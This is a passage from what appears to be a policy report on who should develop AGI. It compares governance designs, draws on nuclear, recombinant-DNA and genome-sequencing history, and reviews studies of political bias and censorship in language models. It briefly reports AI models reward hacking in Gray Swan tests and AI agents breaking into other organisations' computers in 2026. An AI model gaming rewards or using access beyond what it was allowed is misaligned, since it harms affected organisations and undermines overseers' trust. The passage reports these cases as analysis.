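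Miotti compares the plan to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But several countries have built them since then, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent building as well as use. It would also be difficult to define exactly which research came too close to superintelligence. Miotti's argument about feasibility is stronger when he compares the ban with a coalition project. MacAskill's plan also requires members to stop frontier training outside the project, so they would need much of the same monitoring and would have to run an AGI laboratory as well.

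A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily settle who should develop AI. Companies and universities could still build systems below the banned level, and someone would have to check that those systems did not exceed it.

### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement is about how a company's board would behave with AGI, which nobody can yet observe. Bostrom trusts company law because it has a long record, while Forethought distrusts it because that record doesn't include governing the world, and both could be right about the past. The evidence is better on security, where Belfield and Forethought agree that companies need government help and differ mainly on whether the government must also be in charge.

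Other disagreements would remain even if everyone made the same predictions. Bostrom gives weight to the 95.8% of people who would have no vote in an American project. Lazar and Pascal care more about whether people govern as equals, so letting foreigners buy influence wouldn't satisfy them. For each design, the table separates these disagreements from disagreements about predictions.

| Design | Risks it should lower | Risks it may raise | Main dispute about facts | Main dispute about values |
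|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Coups, monopoly | Racing, theft of weights | Can regulators slow the race and secure every company? | How much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to keep power dispersed? |
| Companies with worldwide shareholders | Seizure by the host government, foreign hostility | Rule by the rich, weaker elected governments | Would rivals that owned shares race less? | Should influence depend on money? |
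| One-state project | Theft of weights, racing at home | Coups, conflict with other states | Would China speed up, and would the project's checks hold? | May one country's voters decide for the world? |
| Public developer beside companies | Dependence on a few companies | Political interference, one more racer | Could it keep up and stay cautious? | Is public control worth slower progress? |
| Coalition project | Domination by one country, racing between members | Bureaucracy, more opportunities for spies | Would the United States keep to the treaty once it had AGI? | Is it acceptable to leave out most of the world? |
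| Treaty ban on superintelligence | Loss of control, power concentration | Secret development, loss of benefits | Could inspectors detect violations as computing improves? | Should people give up the possible benefits to avoid the danger? |

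## Historical evidence from nuclear physics and genetics

Nobody has built AGI yet, so there is no record of how different kinds of developer behave once they have it. Earlier technologies give some idea. The American government built the atomic bomb in secret, academic biologists paused their own work on genetic engineering, and publicly funded laboratories raced a company to sequence the human genome. Three episodes are too few to show a pattern, and they differ in much more than who was in charge. But they are over, and good records show who tried to slow each project down or open it up, and whether they succeeded.

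### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Most members of Congress funded it without knowing what the money was for. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explained in a memo that the money came from the budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a fund for "Expediting Production". When the project needed more, officials described it in general terms to a House subcommittee, in secret and off the record. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders passed $800 million this way, and only seven or eight members of Congress knew about it. When one of them apparently told a reporter, the Speaker of the House appealed to the reporter's patriotism to keep the story out of print.

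As a senator, Harry Truman ran a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and he had questions about the Manhattan Project's costs. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop them, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman later became vice president, but he learned about the bomb only after President Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. The previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had heard about the uranium research in July 1941, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and sat on the small group that set policy for it. So a vice president's access depended on whom Roosevelt chose to tell.

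Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project for longer, because he had spies in it. Aftergood (2014) notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Secrecy was more effective at preventing questions from Congress than at keeping information from the Soviet Union.

In October 1941 Roosevelt approved research but told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, not to start production without further permission. This was a check on the program, but Roosevelt alone controlled it and could lift it without telling anyone else.

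Scientists inside the project had less success. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), Germany had made little progress, and an intelligence mission in 1944 ended Allied fears. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of that year because he saw no further reason to build the weapon. People usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience. His departure had no visible effect, perhaps because, as he later wrote, he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues.

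The best-known protest came from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago. On 2 June 1945 its head, Arthur Compton, who wanted scientists to take part in decisions, briefed his staff on the government's deliberations. Nine days later a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, finished the Manhattan Project Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), better known as the Franck Report. The committee warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that an arms race would follow without effective international control. It also argued for demonstrating the bomb before using it on an inhabited city, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

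A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Franck's committee was right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had been more optimistic. His *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), written just before he and Stimson briefed Truman, said the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Truman therefore got his first full account of the bomb from the people with the most invested in it, while the dissenters had to go through their superiors.

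Much of this was due to the war rather than to state ownership. Newspapers and legislators defer to the army in wartime, and so do companies and universities. The Chicago laboratory belonged to a private university, but its staff still had no right to publish their objections. A company building a weapon under the same secrecy rules would probably have treated Rotblat and Franck similarly.

Events after the war are better evidence for openness. Once the bomb was public knowledge, scientists could lobby, and many opposed a bill that they thought would leave atomic energy under military control. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave control to a commission of five civilians and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. Public debate had changed who was in charge within a year of Hiroshima, after internal memos had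 failed to do so.

The Act still kept the government's monopoly on fissile material and imposed strict secrecy on weapons research. Civilian control also disappointed some of the people who had campaigned for it. In *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan describe a furious 1948 letter by Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had supported McMahon's bill. He thought the commission was too afraid of upsetting the armed forces and the most conservative members of Congress. According to Aftergood, the Manhattan Project's methods, such as hiding budgets and telling Congress as little as possible, became the model for secret programmes in the Cold War.

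### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the resulting "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some of them worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

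About 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers, physicians and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

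- **Minimal risk:** lab coats, and no eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory.
- **Low risk:** restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for anything likely to produce a spray.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and host microbes that struggle to multiply outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and rigorously tested host microbes.

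They put off a few experiments because no available precautions seemed good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

This closely resembles the structure of a modern AI safety framework. The most original part was the use of weakened microbes, which many participants expected to make the work far safer and promised to share freely. They also expected to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more.

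The Asilomar rules were only advice, but the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls them the model for the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The NIH was the main American funder of medical research, and a laboratory it funded could lose its grant for ignoring the guidelines. Companies were free to ignore them, although many said they would comply.

Academic culture deserves some credit here. Berg's group published its worries before anyone had been hurt, and scientists from different countries could compare notes because the methods were public. But several other things made restraint unusually easy:

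- The people at greatest risk were the experimenters and their staff.
- Berg and colleagues observed that the technique had no practical application yet, so nobody lost a product or a customer by waiting.
- The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments.
- Governments were already getting involved. A British working party had reported to Parliament the month before the conference, so scientists had reason to write sensible rules before somebody wrote worse ones for them.

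It's also hard to say how much harm Asilomar prevented. Later experience suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH loosened its rules. The episode shows that academics can agree to pause their research, but not that they can contain a technology that turns out to be as dangerous as they feared.

The usual criticism of Asilomar is that scientists were setting rules for their own research. All five organisers were scientists, and Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the participants "an elite group". Their statement covers accidental biological hazards but leaves out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. But the participants probably could not have agreed on anything in a few days without a narrow agenda, and they knew much more about containment than about ethics.

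Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists generally didn't do the research that would settle it. Although molecular biologists were the best at making new organisms, they were not the best judges of what would happen if one escaped. AI developers may likewise not be the best judges of how their models will affect elections or labour markets.

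Residents got a say only later and only in a few places. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel let the research go ahead with extra precautions, so public involvement didn't lead to the ban some scientists had feared.

The Asilomar statement's omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, although it had signed a treaty banning them. A paragraph about weapons would hardly have stopped it. Self-restraint among academics influenced researchers who relied on the same journals and funders, which a military laboratory in a closed state did not need.

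### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the entire human genetic sequence by 2005. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, funded it, and universities and research institutes did most of the work. An American rule had given laboratories six months to release their data. In February 1996 about 50 of the people involved met in Bermuda and agreed on faster release, under what became known as the Bermuda Principles. Laboratories would put any stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably within a day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

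Academics had not always shared data so freely. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler, whose university put the first draft of the genome online, recalls that successful researchers used to hold on to their data for as long as they could. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had found that early sharing caught mistakes and stopped laboratories from duplicating each other's work. This resembles Polanyi's jigsaw, in which each helper can see the pieces the others place. Publishing the raw sequence also made it harder to patent.

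There was a decent case against releasing genetic sequence data within 24 hours. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, said that a laboratory needed longer than that to work out whether its machine was running properly. The vote in Bermuda was unanimous according to official accounts, but Olson, who boycotted the meeting, doubts that even a majority supported it.

The Bermuda Principles survived because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, wanted them and made rapid data release a condition of their grants. Germany, France and Japan had policies that favoured patents, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. China joined in 1999 on the condition that its state funders accepted daily release, so an authoritarian government agreed to the same openness as the other members. Practice was looser than the rule, and in 1997 some centres were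 still releasing data only once a quarter.

Public ownership was neither necessary nor sufficient for openness. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments. A few years later Merck, a drug company, paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours. Merck had a commercial reason to keep the fragments open, because it worried that other companies' patents would block its research.

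In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years. The public Human Genome Project then brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft. Both published drafts in February 2001, and the public project finished in April 2003. Williams (2010) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers credit Celera with the acceleration.

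Some of the speedup might have happened anyway, since Sulston and Waterston already believed in the mid-1990s that they could beat the 2005 deadline by steadily improving existing methods. The hurry also led the public project, which had been aiming for a near-perfect sequence, to release a rough one first. The gaps did little harm before the project fixed them, but a developer who released an AGI before finishing the safety work might not get the chance to fix it later.

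Celera let academics use its data for noncommercial research but not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes. To measure how the restrictions affected later research, Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled for up to two years, out of 27,882 known genes, with other genes that became available in 2001.

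| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The raw gap exaggerates the effect because the public project had sequenced medically important genes first, which left Celera with less important ones. Williams dealt with this in three ways. She adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She checked whether research on the same gene increased once the restrictions ended, and it did. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier scientific interest didn't predict which group a gene fell into, so this comparison is close to a natural experiment. Scientists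 continued to know less about the genes released in 2003, by roughly one year's worth of research.

Williams estimates the overall loss at 20% to 30% of later research and product development. The loss in papers is less certain than that range suggests, because her estimates run from about 12% of the average, with the fullest adjustments, to 45% when she follows the same genes over time. All of them show a loss, though, and it is striking that such short restrictions had effects that lasted for years.

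Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes. The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened without Celera. If Celera caused the whole genome to be sequenced a year or two sooner, that benefit could have outweighed the harm from its restrictions. Other kinds of private control may also do less damage. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research. Perhaps this is because a patent application publishes the sequence, while Celera's contracts limited who could pass it on.

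The genetics case is evidence that a company can speed up a field while making its results harder for others to build on. The speed was clearly welcome in genetics, but with AGI it may be the more worrying of the two effects.

### How similar is AGI?

The table compares the three technologies with AGI on the features most likely to affect whether restraint or openness can last. The entries are rough.

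| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Human genome | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion in wartime money | An ordinary laboratory budget | Roughly $3 billion for the public project | Perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion for one frontier model, on Belfield's forecast |
| Capable developers | One in 1945, two by 1949 | A few laboratories, soon many more | Several large centres and one company | Perhaps ten companies, mostly American and Chinese |
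| Commercial value | None during the war | None yet | Moderate, mostly in drugs and tests | Enormous |
| Ease of copying | Designs were easy to steal, but the material was hard to make | Easy for a trained biologist | Trivial once the data was online | Trivial for the weights, but running them takes chips |
| State interest | Overwhelming | Mostly about safety, apart from secret weapons work | Health and prestige | High, for both military and economic reasons |

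Asilomar is the precedent people would most like to repeat, but it is the least applicable to AGI. The biologists gave up a few months of work that had no paying customers. An AI company that paused for seven months would lose customers and perhaps its best staff, and its investors could object. There were also few enough laboratories in 1974 for one letter to reach nearly all the relevant researchers. The number of AGI developers is small too, but they include companies that are based in rival countries and sell to armed forces.

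The atomic bomb resembles AGI more closely than genetics does in cost and state interest, but a thief would gain more from stealing AGI. Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to produce the plutonium. Somebody who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, and many companies and governments already have those. A secret AGI project would therefore have even more reason to guard its work than the Manhattan Project did, and scientists like Franck and Rotblat would again have nobody outside the project to tell about their concerns.

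Secrecy would be harder to keep this time in one respect, because hundreds of millions of people have used AI, while nobody outside the Manhattan Project had seen an atomic bomb. A government that took over AGI development could hide its newest models, but Congress and the press would still know the technology existed, and they would probably ask questions that Stimson never had to answer.

The Human Genome Project is the closest match to AGI development in ease of copying and commercial rivalry. Its main rule, that laboratories publish gene sequences every night, doesn't carry over, because sequences are fairly harmless to publish and a powerful model's weights may not be. Publishing safety test results or near misses daily would be a more sensible equivalent, but getting rivals to do it would be harder. In both genetics cases, a funder made good intentions a condition of funding, which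 laboratories couldn't easily refuse. AGI companies have no common funder, and their investors mostly want them to beat their competitors.

The private companies building AGI share suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC. A government could make access to advanced chips depend on openness about safety, much as the NIH did with grants. Private companies would still be building AGI, but the state would restrain them.

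## Experiments on whose values models express

Several teams have asked models from different places the same political questions to test whether a model's values depend on who built it. They found clear differences, but most of the teams compared countries rather than types of institution.

### Differences between countries and companies

In the broadest comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about 3,991 people with some political relevance, from heads of state to comedians. They used the six official languages of the United Nations, or as many of them as each model supported.

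Most earlier studies gave models opinion questionnaires. The answers can change when researchers reword a question or reorder the options, and few users ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a slogan. Buyl and colleagues used two stages. They first asked a model, without mentioning opinions, to describe a person, such as the American leaker Edward Snowden. Then they opened a new conversation, showed the model its description and asked how positive it was about the person, on a five-point scale.

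They also labelled each person with political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each of 61 tags. The answers differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the nationalist end.

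The developer's region also made a difference. Western models gave relatively positive descriptions of people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups. The gap was widest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Because this comparison changes both country and language, it can't separate their effects.

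Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok leaned towards people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Meta's models resembled Google's, and those of Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok. This is some evidence against the idea that legal form predicts a model's values, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have a public mission written into their structure. But five companies are too few to rule out chance.

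Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan were on opposite sides in how they treated supporters of the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suspect that Baidu was aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at international rankings. If so, a company's market affects its model's politics even when the government and language are the same.

Each model rated its own writing, which weakens the method because a model that wrote neutral descriptions but rated them generously would look the same as one that wrote flattering descriptions. Having a single outside model rate all the descriptions would have distinguished these cases. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could add up when so many people use the models.

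### Chinese content rules

China has the most explicit legal requirements for a model's politics. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by the European think tank CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025.

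Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, looked for the effects of such rules in models' answers. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, taking the topics from events that censors had kept off social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. They classed 30 questions as less sensitive, after checking that a censored Chinese search engine returned information on those topics. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations each.

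When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers as completely inaccurate if they left out the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate of these, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within the American range, though BaiChuan refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong.

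Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others avoided the subject. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be deliberate censorship, or the model may have hallucinated because censors had already removed most Chinese text about Liu.

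Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than the content rules. The developer's country affected refusals more than the language of the question did, although every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese. This suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole cause, since its effect should depend mainly on the language. Lower capability also seems unlikely to explain the refusals, because it should hurt performance on ordinary questions too, and the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. DeepSeek was also close to the best American models when Pan and Xu tested it, yet it refused over a third of the questions.

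The timing also fits, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect and refused far less than the Chinese models released later. But Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish cause, because they observed existing models, and the Chinese and American ones differed in many ways the study didn't control for.

The content rules still seem the most likely main cause, partly because the regulator says it enforces them. In its public account of a 2025 campaign, it reports that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. The law therefore affects models through the same choices about data, training and filtering that every developer makes. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*,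 describe compliance as a complex challenge for the companies.

This is good evidence for the part of the argument about political setting, but little evidence for the part about companies. The Chinese state could make companies do the censoring without building the models itself. Pan and Xu contrast China's rules with legislation in democracies, which doesn't extend a censorship system to AI. However, the American government has also pressured developers over their models' values.

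### The effect of asking in Mandarin

An experiment on eight models shows how much their answers can depend on language. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked each model 39 survey-style questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy and whether thinking about the leader evoked fear. The models answered on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted the average into a "FavScore" from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). They classed each leader as democratic or authoritarian using an academic database of political regimes.

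They also asked each model for a role model from each of 222 nationalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the eight models, then judged which of the people named were political figures and whether those figures were democratic or authoritarian. In the table, the gap is the average FavScore of democratic leaders minus that of authoritarian ones. The last two columns give the share of political role models that Gemini classed as authoritarian.

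| Model | Developer's country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin | Authoritarian role models, English | Authoritarian role models, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 | 33.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 | 36.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 | 35.2% | 41.4% |
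| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 | 34.6% | 40.2% |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 | 42.9% | 37.7% |

Every model rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones in both languages, but for six of the eight the gap was smaller in Mandarin. Every model also rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin. Part of that increase is a general rise in favourability, because six of the models rated democratic leaders higher too. The gaps are also fairly small, since a gap of 0.15 is less than a quarter of a point on the original four-point scale.

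The developer's country predicts surprisingly little about a model's results. In English, both Chinese models favoured democratic leaders over authoritarian ones by a wider margin than four of the five American models did, and DeepSeek had the smallest share of authoritarians among the role models it named. In Mandarin, a French model had the smallest margin. Grok had the widest margin in both languages, though it and Claude refused so often that their scores are less reliable. Grok also looks more hostile to authoritarian leaders than its preference for centralised authority in the earlier study might suggest, so a model's apparent politics depends a lot on the test.

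Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes in people. One of the statements is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." All eight models agreed with the statements more in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

"Role model" is ambiguous, and the models often seem to have taken it to mean a famous national leader, so these results don't mean that any model favors dictatorship. When the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits society, the models named fewer authoritarian figures, but still named some.

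### State media in the training data

Text from state media is one plausible reason models answer differently in Mandarin. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence through six linked studies. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and nearly 200,000 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use for training, for long passages that matched these articles.

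Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in commercial models. They gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that their training data included the text.

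The team then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. One set was government-scripted news, another was other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and another was a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

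After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other documents had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after further training on scripted news it replied that China was a democratic country.

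This is the strongest causal evidence from these experiments, because the researchers changed the training data and kept the rest of the process the same. State media's effect on larger commercial models, whose developers use different data mixtures and much more elaborate training, is less certain. Waight and colleagues therefore compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Human raters who didn't know which was which judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answers no more often than chance. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

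The effect probably isn't limited to China. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but they argue that state media best explains all six.

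A private company in a democracy can therefore pass on an authoritarian government's views without taking orders from that government or even knowing that it is passing them on. Having several companies doesn't solve this if they all train on the same web text. But the research gives a practical reason for openness. Anyone can download CulturaX, so the team could count the copied passages in it, while for commercial models they had to rely on half-finished sentences.

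### Post-training and an owner's instructions

Developers can also change a model's politics on purpose after pre-training. Anthropic has tried to make Claude politically "even-handed" and reports a score of 94% on its own evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). The score measures how well Claude meets Anthropic's idea of even-handedness, which others may not share. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality can't be defined, because every answer has to emphasise some things over others.

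A model can also be less even-handed in one language than in another. In the audit by Waight and colleagues, an AI judge rated an earlier version of Claude Opus more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88% of the time.

The quickest way to change a model's answers is to change its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each user's conversation. Retraining a large model takes time and money, but someone with access to the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour for millions of users within minutes.

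Waight and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. No government order or Chinese-style law required the change. The episode shows that a few people inside a private company in a democracy can shift the views that a widely used model expresses. The acknowledgement doesn't establish that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, asked for the change, but he would have the same power, because an owner who controls a company can choose who writes its chatbot's instructions.

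The American setting may still have helped. xAI publicly admitted the change, and Grok's original system prompts became available to outsiders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used them in a small case study. Publishing the prompts is useful, but it doesn't show how the company trained the model, and outsiders have to trust that the company actually uses the published prompts.

Grok's problem was also easy to notice because the chatbot kept returning to one subject. If someone had made it slightly more favourable to one party's politicians, users might never have noticed. Detecting such a change would take repeated measurements like those of Buyl and colleagues, preferably by someone the company doesn't pay.

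Some deliberate changes are benign. OpenGPT-X, a German research consortium, designed its model Teuken to reflect European values better than models trained mostly on English do. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers towards the progressive end. The consortium's intentions may explain this, but so may Teuken's small size and unusual mix of languages.

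### How to test the type of institution

None of these experiments compares fully open university models with corporate ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested only companies' models, as did Waight and colleagues. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken comes closest to a civil group's model, but no corporate model differs from it only in who built it. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins might help explain its low refusal rate, but its early release could explain it equally well.

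The published data from the study by Buyl and colleagues might allow one rough comparison between public and private developers. The study's 19 models include one from Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, and one from the technology company Yandex. Both work under the same government and in the same main language. A difference between the two models could still come from their size or training, and the comparison would provide no evidence about public developers in a democracy.

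A proper experiment would give every team the same pre-trained model, budget and deadline. The teams would come from universities, companies, nonprofits and government laboratories in one democracy, and each would write its own guidelines and post-train the model. People who didn't know which team had made which model would then compare the models' answers. In a second version, each team could also filter a shared pool of training text, since institutions may differ in what they leave out.

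The experiment would need many teams. Suppose that teams of the same type differ from one another by a standard deviation of σ on some measure of political values. With k teams of each type, the standard error of the difference between two types is at least

σ√(2/k),

no matter how many questions each model answers. With three teams of each type this is 0.82σ, and with twenty it is 0.32σ. A difference usually has to be about twice the standard error to stand out from chance, so three teams could reveal only a very large effect of institutional type. Asking about 3,991 people gives a precise picture of each model, but it doesn't add any developers.

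The case for universities and companies in democracies is largely that they can resist improper pressure, and even this experiment could miss that because nobody would be pressuring the teams. The researchers could therefore have a funder or manager ask some teams, chosen at random, to make the model more flattering to a particular politician, and record how many teams refused, told an outsider or quietly complied. The participants would have to agree beforehand to an experiment involving some deception, and they might be braver in a study than when their jobs were at stake.

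A cheaper approach is to study developers that change owners or legal form. Researchers could test these developers' models regularly before and after the change, and compare them with models from developers that made no such change. They would need several cases, because a developer that changes owners often changes its staff and products too.

### Expressed opinions and safe conduct

How favorably a model describes a president is weak evidence of whether the model is safe. None of these studies tested whether a model would help someone build a weapon, hide its own mistakes or ignore an instruction to stop. A model could describe human rights activists favorably and still help a secret police force find them, if nobody had trained it to refuse.

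Refusals should be interpreted with the same caution. BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of Pan and Xu's questions, which shows that a developer can restrict a model heavily when the law requires it. The same techniques could make a model refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, but only if the developer used them for that.

Models from the same country also differ widely in how safely they behave, as Gray Swan found when it tested American companies' models for reward hacking. Someone who chose a model for its liberal opinions could easily get one of the worst behaved.

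Researchers could check how closely models' opinions and conduct are related by giving the same models practical tasks as well as questions. For example, a model could act as an assistant to a fictional government that asks it to list protesters to arrest or draft a decree postponing an election. If models with a wide FavScore gap were no more likely to refuse than those with a narrow one, their preference for democratic leaders would be little use as a safeguard.

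## Case reports on companies' safeguards under competition

To judge whether a developer will hold back a release that a rival is about to match, one has to look at what companies did when their safeguards put them at a competitive disadvantage. A model's answers to political questions can't show this. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best cases because they compete at the frontier, wrote a public mission into their legal structures, and have long public records. In 2026 both also had to explain why their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers.

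### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donors were unlikely to cover the cost of frontier training, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to raise the rest.

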